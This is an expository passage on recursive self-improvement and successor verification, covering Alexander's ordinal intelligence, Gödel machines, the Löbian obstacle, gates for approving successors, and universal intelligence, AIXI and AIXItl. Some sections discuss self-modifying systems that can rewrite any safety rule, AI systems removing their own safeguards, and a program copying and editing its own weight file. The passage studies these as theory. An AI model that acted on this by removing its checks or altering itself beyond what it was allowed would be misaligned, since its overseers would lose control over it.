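A real machine keeps revising what it knows as it observes the world, so Alexander imagines cutting off its senses and having it list what it knows, which gives a fixed set of statements. In the full thought experiment, several agents simultaneously receive the command to "do nothing but utter facts" until further notice. They may reason in any terms, but they may state only facts about programs, notations and what the agents know.

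The command has to refer to itself because, when one agent makes a statement about what another knows, "knows" means what the other would state if it received this same command and then lost its sensory input. An agent may therefore report another agent's knowledge without sharing it. In Alexander's example, Agent 4 learns that Agent 5's mathematics professor told Agent 5 that ε₀ is an ordinal, and that Agent 5 trusts the professor. Agent 4 can then state that Agent 5 knows ε₀ is an ordinal, but it cannot state that ε₀ is an ordinal unless it also trusts Agent 5.

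Trust can also make a well-behaved agent untruthful, because it may repeat falsehoods that an agent it trusts asserts out of spite. So the experiment turns a group of real machines into idealised agents only if none of them relies on an unreliable source.

One objection is that a child may learn things after its parent has made it. The parent knows the child's code at the moment of creation, but not what the child will see later. Alexander replies that at any given moment a machine has made only finitely many observations, so before the experiment begins, we could tell the parent exactly what the child has observed so far. The parent would then again know all it needs about the child.

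Suppose a parent at level ω builds a child that can listen to a teacher, and the teacher tells the child that the loop for ω is a notation. The child's level rises to at least ω+1. If we tell the parent what the child heard, and the parent still knows that the child is truthful, then the parent also learns that the loop is a notation and overtakes the child again. If nobody tells the parent, it stays at ω and the child outranks it.

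Alexander's reply therefore compares the child with a better-informed parent, not with the parent as it was when it built the child. It also assumes that the parent still knows the child is truthful after the child has listened to strangers, which is a much stronger assumption than that the parent knew this when the child was new. These points don't undermine the theorem as a claim about parents working alone, because the teacher is outside help. But a machine that lets its child learn from others has no guarantee of staying ahead of it.

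### Speed and practical ability

A child can be far more useful than its parent even if every premise holds. An agent's level depends on what it would list given unlimited time, so speed doesn't affect it. An agent that lists one statement per second has the same level as an agent that lists the same statements at one per century. Alexander accepts that a faster child may do better than its parent when there is a time limit.

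The theorem applies even if the child takes too much computation to simulate, because the parent only has to edit the child's code. Alexander correctly compares this to functional programming languages such as Haskell, in which a programmer can combine and transform functions without running them. This makes the theorem harder to get around than it first appears. However fast the child is, the parent needs only a few steps of reasoning to get a notation for an ordinal larger than any the child will ever name.

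The higher level that the parent reaches in those few steps may also mean little. The parent surpasses the child by writing a program that amounts to "everything the child would name", not by having a better idea about ordinals. This is like winning a contest to name the largest number by answering "whatever you say, plus one". Alexander's main reason for treating the level as a measure of intelligence was that reaching a higher one takes creativity and the ability to generalise. A parent that uses its child's program in this way needs neither, only the child's code and a reason to trust it.

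The parent may be unable to use what the child can do. Suppose the child can design a bridge in an hour and the parent would need a thousand years. The parent would still outrank the child in Alexander's sense, but the child would be more useful to anyone who wants a bridge.

A lower level does limit what an agent can prove in mathematics. Agents use ordinals to prove that certain processes always end, and an agent that cannot recognise large enough ordinals will miss some of these proofs. For example, Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the hydra in their game always dies. A child at a low level might therefore be unable to prove that some program halts, although its parent could. Few practical tasks depend on ordinals anywhere near that size.

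Real machines are least likely to satisfy the premise that the parent knows its child is truthful. Engineers test a new system, find that it works well enough, and use it without a proof that everything it believes is true. The theorem would not apply to a machine that judged its successors this way. It covers a more cautious machine that builds a successor only once it can prove that the successor is right. Under Alexander's conditions, that machine can have only successors at a lower level than its own, and its line must eventually end.

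## Can a parent verify that its successor is better?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. A Gödel machine may change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and may do it badly. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware and starting code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the rewards and costs of actions, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms can describe the starting code without circularity because a program can obtain its own text.

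The axioms also define utility, which in the standard case is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Time spent computing counts as a cost. The searcher produces pairs, each made of a rewrite and a proof, until one of the proofs ends in

utility(make this rewrite now) > utility(carry on without it).

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a general method that has a very long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever earns a reward every time. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever, so the machine rewrites itself to do that. It doesn't need to calculate the utility of either option, only to prove which is larger.

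Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This is because "carry on without it" includes continuing the search and making any better rewrite that turns up later. If waiting were better, the right-hand side of the inequality would be at least as large as the left, and the machine could not have proved the inequality.

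This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the rewrite only with what this machine would otherwise have done. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never have found. As in the consistency-adding lineage, the machine also has to rely on its designer for true axioms, because consistent ones are not always enough.

The machine also misses every useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber accepts this, and adds that a real machine must also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. The search is efficient only in theory. It gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the time, and it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best program would need. But if programs are built from ten possible instructions, the constant for a program of 20 instructions is about 10^20. At a billion steps per second, that program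 might not run its first step for thousands of years.

Schmidhuber argues that these limits should not worry us, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This reasoning is incomplete, because tests can support a change that nobody can prove useful. Later coding agents modelled on the Gödel machine rely on benchmarks for such support.

Verification is harder still if the rewritten machine will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs. Schmidhuber is right that a proof of the inequality automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from this one. But to find such a proof, the machine may first have to show that its successor's proofs will be correct.

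### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory can rarely vouch for its own proofs. Let S be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical statement that S proves A. Löb's theorem is:

**If S proves "Prov(A) → A", then S proves A.**

So S can prove "if I prove A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

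1. Suppose S proves "Prov(A) → A" but does not prove A.
2. Since S does not prove A, we can add "not A" to S without causing a contradiction. Call the resulting consistent theory S′.
3. S′ proves "not A" and "Prov(A) → A", so it proves that S does not prove A.
4. If S does not prove A, then S′ is consistent, and S′ can prove this simple fact about proofs. So S′ proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

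### The obstacle for agents that act on proofs

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that Löb's theorem creates a problem for a machine that acts only on proofs. Weaver (2013) explains the problem through a series of cases in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*.

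Suppose a machine reasons in S and may press a button only after it has proved A. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that S proves A, but it cannot infer A. It has to obtain the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises without an assistant. The machine might have a short proof that S proves A and still be unable to press the button, because the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

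Letting the machine press the button whenever it proves either A or Prov(A) would solve both problems, except when A is a general statement such as "every whole number has property *F*". The machine may be able to prove that S proves *F* of each number, yet be unable to prove that every number has *F*. No choice of S avoids this. Let *F* be the property of not coding a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that S proves *F* of each number. If a number does not code such a proof, S can prove this by a finite check. If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number has *F*. But if S could conclude that every number has *F*, it would prove its own consistency.

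The problem is worst when the machine wants to hand over control. Suppose a parent takes an action only if it has proved in S that the action will achieve a goal G. It considers switching on a child that has the same goal, follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The child will take some action.
2. The child takes an action only if S proves that the action achieves G.
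3. So S proves that the action the child takes achieves G.
4. So the action the child takes achieves G.

The parent cannot derive line 4 from line 3. To do so, it would need to prove, for each action *b* that the child might take, that if S proves that *b* achieves G, then *b* does achieve G. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it already proves that *b* achieves G. The parent would therefore have to work out for itself which actions the child might take and what they would lead to, which would leave it little reason to build the child.

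The child in this example is no more intelligent than its parent. The parent could not approve it even if it were an exact copy, or a copy that runs twice as fast. The obstacle therefore does not depend on the child's intelligence, and it applies whether or not the successor would be useful.

The problem also arises outside machines that prove theorems in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. Löb's theorem needs only three assumptions about an agent that can form self-referential sentences: that its knowledge is deductively closed, that it knows what it knows, and that it knows every theorem of its logic. As a result, several of the standard logics become inconsistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this by giving up some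 of the usual assumptions.

### Weaker successors

Weaver's simplest remedy is to let the child think but not act. The parent can then treat the child as an assistant, with instructions for which of its reports to act on. But the parent must take every action itself, and a machine that rewrites itself must not change the parts that control its actions.

Another remedy is to give the child a weaker theory than its parent's. Suppose S₁ is S₀ plus the axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true. A parent that reasons in S₁ can approve a child that reasons in S₀, because it can now get from line 3 to line 4. In the same way, a parent that reasons in S₂ can approve a child that reasons in S₁, and so on. But a parent that starts with S₁₀ can have at most ten generations of descendants this way. This is the reverse of the consistency-adding lineage, since each parent knows that its child's theory is sound,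 but each child can prove less than its parent.

The first loss can be very small. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, so a parent using ZFC could give its child only the first billion and prove them consistent. It could even prove that everything they imply about whole numbers is true. But the child could not do the same for a grandchild with the same billion axioms, so the grandchild would need a weaker set.

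### Chains that descend forever

A lineage could continue indefinitely if its theories could keep getting weaker without ever reaching a weakest theory. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it should activate the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed in advance. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable.

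Weaver's construction uses assertibility, where □A means roughly that A has a perfect rational justification. An agent may infer □A from A, and □B from □A and □(A → B), but it has no general rule for inferring A from □A. A theory with suitable axioms for □ can prove that all its theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory doesn't prove that they are all true. If we let a machine act on □A wherever it could act on A, it can trust its assistant.

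To get an endless lineage, Weaver attaches a number to each agent: κ₁ to the first, κ₂ to the second, and so on. Agent 1 does not have to prove that its action achieves G. It has to prove only that the action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, in the sense that □□□...□G holds with κ₁ boxes. Agent 2 needs κ₂ boxes. The shared theory includes the axioms

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, ...

Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will act only on a proof that its action gives G preceded by κ₂ boxes. It also knows that whatever the theory proves is assertible, which adds one box. It therefore concludes that activating agent 2 gives G preceded by κ₂ + 1 boxes, which equals κ₁, the number its own rule requires. Agent 2 and every later agent can approve their successors in the same way.

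No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent with the original theory if that theory is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and we can satisfy any finite set of them by making κ₁ large enough. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an online post, describes a related method with an unspecified number κ. One worry in the post's discussion is that some agent in the chain will discover that κ is too small. The reply is that the agents never discover anything about κ, so each can always approve a successor.

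The drawback is that Weaver's agents never prove that they will achieve G. They prove only a weaker statement, which is G with a certain number of boxes in front of it. There is some reassurance in the version without the numbers κ, where if the original theory is sound, no false statement of arithmetic is provable with any finite number of boxes in front of it. But a parent that wants to know whether its descendants will achieve G can still prove only the weaker statement.

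### Why these chains do not refute Alexander

Before Alexander's papers, the logicians Saul Kripke and Albert Visser had constructed infinite descending chains of theories. These chains seem to contradict Alexander's result that total endorsement cannot continue forever, but Alexander points out that they work only in weaker languages, which lack strong second-order predicates (those that concern all sets of numbers at once).

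"Is an ordinal notation" is a predicate of this kind. If we add it, with its intended meaning, and the rule about notations to every theory in an infinite chain, Alexander's result applies. Some theory in the chain then either isn't truthful or can't establish that the next one is. Without the predicate, the theories have no levels that must decrease, and the chain can continue forever without either failure.

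Alexander's theorem would not apply to the agents in Weaver's chain even if their language were richer. They are not truthful in Alexander's sense, because no ordinary numbers make all their axioms about κ true. Each agent also knows only that the next agent's theorems are assertible.

### Trust without proof

An agent can also work with probabilities instead of certainty, which helps with self-reference. Consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not settle on any probability for it. If its probability were below one half, it would know the sentence was true and should raise the probability to 1. If it were one half or more, it would know the sentence was false and should lower the probability to 0. An agent that knows its probabilities only to within a tiny error can settle at one half and remain unsure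 whether its exact probability is below that.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. The algorithm comes to rely on its later probabilities. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. But this is guaranteed only in the limit, so nobody can say when it starts to hold reliably, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only the algorithm's own future probabilities, whereas a parent may want to build a child that works quite differently.

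Small risks also accumulate over a lineage. If each parent is 99.9% certain that its child is sound, and the risks are independent, the chance that a thousand generations are all sound is about 37%.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a similar possibility for "heuristic estimators", which are procedures that would estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. An estimator that trusted itself would change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing it. The paper describes such self-trust as plausible because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but adds that investigating it properly would require a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work.

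In *Understanding Trust*, Demski asks this question about agents that choose actions by expected utility instead of by proof, and sketches conditions under which their properties persist. Demski wants to ensure that an AI system won't be motivated to remove its own safeguards, which matters even if its successors are no more intelligent than it is.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

A gate is a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. It might check proofs, run tests or use a trained model as a reviewer. Moser and colleagues proved that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

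Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it halts and outputs 1. Otherwise, it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, and suppose that someone has built a perfect gate. We can then write a program *q* that does the following:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*.
3. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

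The gate always halts, so *q* does too. If the gate accepts *q*, *q* scores 0 and is no better than *p*. If the gate rejects *q*, *q* scores 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so it isn't perfect. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided some program scores higher than another.

A gate can avoid accepting bad successors by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A Gödel machine with sound axioms also accepts no bad successors and is more useful than a gate that rejects everything, but Moser and colleagues show that a gate of its type must miss infinitely many improvements. With the simple score, *q* improves on *p* if *q* scores 1 and *p* scores 0. No program can list all such pairs, because it would have to list all the programs that score 0, including those that run forever. But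 a program can list every pair that has a proof by searching through all proofs. If that list lacked only finitely many improvements, we could add them by hand and have a program that lists every improvement, which is impossible.

The gate must judge every candidate correctly, which may be more than a parent needs, since one good child is enough. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, which reads the code of a program that lists proposals and must pick an improvement whenever the list contains one. No searcher can always do this either. Suppose that the list consists of a program *q* followed by endless copies of *p*, and that *q* runs the searcher on this same list. If the searcher picks *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the searcher does not pick *q*, then *q* outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

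Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and answers correctly with probability at least two-thirds. It has only finitely many possible runs on any given pair, so another program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness.

Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. Moser and colleagues exempt a gate that consults a human, because it is not a purely computable procedure, but consulting a human would count as outside help for a parent working alone.

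### How much of this is Rice's theorem?

If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others do not, then by Rice's theorem (1953) no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For any fixed *p*, being better than *p* is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is therefore close to a restatement of Rice's. They claim to add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the result about searchers, and a way to recover the guarantees by limiting the tests.

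The explicit candidate adds only a little, because a well-known proof of Rice's theorem uses the same kind of self-referring program. The result about searchers adds more, because Rice's theorem does not cover picking one good program from a list. Moser and colleagues have also written versions of the theorems in the proof checker Lean, covering gates, searchers and limited tests.

All these impossibility results concern the worst case. They show that every gate fails on some candidate, but the candidate in the proof runs the gate and does the opposite. A parent that writes its own successors can avoid writing any like that. It might consider only changes it can check, such as replacing a slow subroutine with a faster one that provably gives the same answers. The theorems don't rule out a long series of such changes.

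Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar argument. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence by performance on a specified distribution of tasks within specified limits on time, memory and other resources, and argues that no computable procedure, including one the agent runs on itself, can certify it without ever making a mistake. Majumdar concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement that rely on self-certification are "ill-posed". But a plan that only needs the certificates it issues to be correct can tolerate a procedure that fails to certify some systems that qualify. Also, Rice's theorem alone covers only properties that don't depend on how long a program takes, while Majumdar's definition includes a time limit. If there are finitely many tasks and every limit is fixed, a procedure could in principle test the agent on all of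 them.

### What limited tests can guarantee

Moser and colleagues make this idea precise. Suppose we give a program a score of 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps, consider only a fixed number of proposals, and limit the time for producing each one. A searcher can then run every proposal for *T* steps and return the first that beats *p*. It always halts, returns only programs that improve the limited score, and finds one whenever the proposals include one.

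The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search before answering. The search takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The time limit can differ for each *p*, as long as the searcher can calculate it beforehand.

Real agents act in an environment, where the score may be an average over many possible outcomes. The recovery still works if there are finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a time limit on each step, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. If the probabilities and rewards can be any computable real numbers, no procedure can always tell whether one score is greater than another, because the two might be equal. In that case, the gate can accept only changes whose advantage clearly exceeds some margin.

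However, the guarantee covers only the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which that score rises with every update while the true score falls. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the original program does them all correctly but too slowly to pass any test. The first update makes one task fast and breaks another. The next does the same to two more tasks, and so on. After 50 updates, the program does 50 tasks quickly and fails the other 50:

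| Updates | Correct within the time limit | Correct with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

A gate that checks only the limited score would accept every update, and each acceptance would be correct by that score. No candidate tries to deceive the gate or refers to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the process proposing updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

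Whether the series is a decline also depends on what the parent needs. The final program is better if answers are useless to the parent after the time limit, but if the limit was only for the tester's convenience, the true score matters.

### Must a self-improver be able to simulate itself?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a modern counterpart to von Neumann's critical size. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without human help only if it can simulate its own code, an ability they call introspection. The paper's theorems about programs do not establish its claims about language models.

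The theorems rest on Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable transformation of program texts, the recursion theorem gives a program that behaves as if the transformation had been applied to its own text. Zhang and colleagues choose a transformation that runs a program for at most *T* steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. The resulting program tests its own code and writes a modified version, which can then do the same. The time limit is necessary because the transformation must always halt.

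They prove that such a program can reach any program text in a finite number of modifications. Their proof works through all possible texts with an evaluator that accepts everything. It therefore shows that every part of the program can change, including any safety rule written into it, but not that the program ever improves. They also use Rice's theorem to prove that no evaluator can always tell whether a modification is an improvement.

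If we replace the evaluator with a proof checker and the modifier with a search for proofs, the program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem then applies to the program, as Zhang and colleagues show, and so do the Gödel machine's limits.

Their main argument that introspection is necessary is a theorem about systems that can make any edit to any part of themselves without getting their own code from outside. Such a system must contain a complete description of itself and something that can read it. The proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the system must output its whole text, so it must be able to produce a complete description of itself.

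This proof assumes that a system modifies itself by writing out a complete successor. A program that could overwrite one line of its own file wouldn't need a description of the rest of its code, and it could make the empty edit, which changes nothing, by doing nothing. The theorem also concerns systems that can make every possible edit, whereas improvement may need only a few kinds. It explicitly excludes random changes, so it doesn't show that a lineage needs introspection to improve by mutation and selection.

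The introspection threshold is still a conjecture. Informally, the conjecture is that systems below the threshold accumulate errors and level off or decline, while systems above it keep improving. Zhang and colleagues say the formal results do not guarantee that performance will rise, because that depends on how the system evaluates and modifies itself. They also have no numerical measure of how close a system is to the threshold.

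For ordinary programs, the threshold would be very low, because even a short program can obtain and simulate its own text. Most programs that do this will never improve at anything. Introspection might still be necessary for sustained improvement, but it does not distinguish good self-improvers from bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe current language models as "quasi-introspective". In the experiments they review, models can partly predict their own behaviour and estimate whether their answers are right, but not reliably. They argue that a model has no established access to its own weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and that the weights would not fit into the text it can process at once. They add that a standard model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it produces each word, although writing out its reasoning partly overcomes this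 limit.

These observations describe how people currently build and run the models, and they do not follow from Kleene's theorem. They might not apply to a larger system that contains the model. A program with permission to read the file of weights could copy it, run the copy and test a modified version, even if the model could never read all the weights at once. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by requiring the self-description to cover the whole system that is to improve, including the model and the code around it. Whether such a system has introspection depends partly on which files it may read and change.

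## Measures of intelligence based on performance

Most proposals for measuring machine intelligence rank agents by how well they do things such as winning games or solving problems, rather than by what they know, as Alexander does. On such a scale, a parent can build a child that outscores it, even if the parent knows everything about the child.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

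Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any history. It can be a game, a puzzle or a simulated world.
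- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(*μ*) is the environment's descriptive complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The programming language is fixed in advance, and Legg and Hutter call it the reference machine.
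- 2^(−K(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would say 10 is the intelligent answer to a test question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Agents that guess 10 score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

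No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a practical substitute.

### A parent that scores less than its child

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In all three, the agent acts by typing characters. The parent ignores its observations and types out the text of its child, a program that learns from its observations. The parent occasionally types the right character by chance.

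| Environment | Weight | Parent's reward | Child's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the letter on the screen | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Type the next letter of the alphabet | 1/4 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Play noughts and crosses | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The parent scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.03, and the child scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.75.

The parent had no outside help, because the child's text was in its code from the start. The parent may also know the child's code and that the child is truthful. In that case, Alexander's theorem implies that the parent has higher ordinal intelligence than the child, provided both are agents the theorem covers. A performance measure can still rank the child higher without contradiction, because it measures something different from ordinal intelligence.

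The same argument applies to the full measure, universal intelligence. For any agent with a reasonable score, someone can write a program that prints that agent's source code and otherwise performs badly. Some parents can therefore produce a child that scores higher than they do, though this doesn't show that every parent can.

The parent does nothing but write code, and the measure typically gives such specialists low scores. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the simple program can exploit regularities in many environments, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

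### Crediting the parent with its child's ability

The parent scores 0.03 even though it can produce a child that scores 0.75, which may seem unfair. A different parent could build the child before its first action, then pass each observation to the child and type whatever the child chooses. This parent responds to every history exactly as the child does, so they are the same agent in the formula and both score 0.75.

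If the parent has to type out the child's text to build it, the parent loses the rewards it could have earned while typing. Suppose each environment lasts 100,000 rounds and spreads its rewards evenly, and the child's text is 2,000 characters long. The parent then loses at most 2% of the available reward, so it scores at least 0.73, provided the late start doesn't otherwise reduce the child's performance.

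The loss can be much larger in environments that give most of their reward early. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 2^(−*k*) in round *k* whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that gets no reward in the first ten rounds misses 99.9% of the total available.

Whether a child can outperform its parent therefore depends on what we count as the parent's performance. If we count what each agent does by default, a parent that only prints code scores far lower than its child.

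If we instead count everything an agent could do with unlimited time, including through agents it builds, no child can beat its parent, because the parent could achieve whatever the child achieves by building the child and letting it act. This is true by definition, so we learn nothing about the agents from it. This measure also rates the program that prints every possible string far too highly. Like this measure, ordinal intelligence ignores how long an agent takes.

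With a time limit, a parent can again build a child better than itself. Suppose each action is due within a second, and the parent needs an hour to build the child. During that hour, the parent misses thousands of deadlines that the child would have met. The child is therefore the better choice to run for the next hour, even though the parent could eventually do everything the child does.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing time out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some discovery removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat matched human thinking with a smaller brain, we would not call it more intelligent than a person. They would count even an impossibly large table of answers as fully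 intelligent, as long as it worked.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is less sure how to separate speed from intelligence. He asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same responses is more intelligent. He points out that if an agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, their interaction doesn't change. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. An agent's speed therefore matters only relative to an external clock, which the formula for universal intelligence does not include.

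### AIXI

The agent with the highest universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced the history so far.
2. It weights each one by its simplicity and by how likely that environment was to produce this history.
3. It works out the average future reward of every possible course of action, using those weights.
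4. It takes the first action of the best course, waits for the next observation, and starts again.

AIXI maximises the weighted average that defines the score, so no agent can score higher, including any successor AIXI might build. But no program can implement AIXI, because that would require the exact Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment, which is uncomputable.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that programs can get as close to AIXI's score as we like without reaching it. The paper uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, so a program can store AIXI's responses for enough early rounds in a table, do anything after that, and still score within the desired distance of AIXI.

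It follows that every program has a possible child with a higher score, but the program may not be able to find it. No program can print the whole series of larger and larger tables, because that would amount to computing AIXI, which is uncomputable.

### AIXItl

A program can take a different route towards AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. The letter *t* stands for the number of steps a program may take per round, and *l* for the greatest length a program may have. AIXItl considers programs that choose an action in each round and also state how much future reward they expect to earn. It works like this:

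1. It goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps each program that some proof shows never overrates itself.
2. It discards the programs longer than *l*.
3. In every round, it runs all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps each. A program that has not answered by then gets a rating of zero.
4. It takes the action chosen by the program with the highest rating.

The proofs are necessary because a bad program could otherwise be chosen every round by predicting a huge reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl's provably justified rating is always at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has such a proof. Like the Gödel machine, AIXItl misses programs that work well but have no short proof.

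AIXItl is a short program whose limits, *l* and *t*, are numbers in its text, so doubling either one makes the text only about one bit longer. A parent running AIXItl could print a child that differs only in having larger limits, the child could do the same, and so on forever. Larger limits never remove a candidate, so the best rating in any given situation never falls, and Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as the limits grow. In principle, then, a parent without outside help could start a lineage that keeps getting better, although the programs' descriptive complexity hardly grows and later generations add no new ideas.

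AIXItl needs about 2^*l* × *t* steps per round, which for *l* = 100 is roughly 10^30 times as many as a single program is allowed. Checking the proofs before the first round takes longer still. Each extra ten bits of program length multiplies the time per round by about a thousand, so this lineage improves only if someone keeps supplying computing time. If we count that as outside help, the parent is not working alone. A measure that credits agents with everything they could do in unlimited time would credit the first program with the whole lineage, because it could have raised its own limits.

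### Bounded scores and shrinking gains

No agent can score above 1, so if every generation scores higher than the last, forever, the gains must shrink toward zero. Fewer than a hundred generations can each gain 0.01 or more, and fewer than a million can each gain a millionth or more.

Hutter uses chess to explain why such a limit may or may not matter. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and successive programs approach it with scores of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last. But if we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs score 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, without limit. Both scales put the programs in the same order. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, where the best player seems only slightly better than one that scores 0.999.

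He adds that among agents that are all close to AIXI, one with a tiny advantage might still win every contest for resources. He compares this to a race decided by a fraction of a second, though he calls the analogy weak.

The weights are another reason that small gains in universal intelligence can be important. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, an agent that went from hopeless to perfect at chess and changed in no other way would gain at most 2^(−1,000). A child agent could master a thousand difficult professions and still have almost the same universal intelligence as its parent.

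### Rankings depend on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of a parent and its child. In the example with three environments, suppose a new reference machine has a 1-bit program for a fourth environment. This environment gives the full reward to an agent that types exactly what the parent types, and gives no further reward after a wrong character. The programs for the other three environments each become one bit longer, so the weights of those environments fall to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

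The parent now scores 0.5 + 0.015 = 0.515, and the child scores 0.375, assuming it earns nothing in the new environment. Neither agent has changed, and a program written for the old machine needs only one extra bit to run on the new one.

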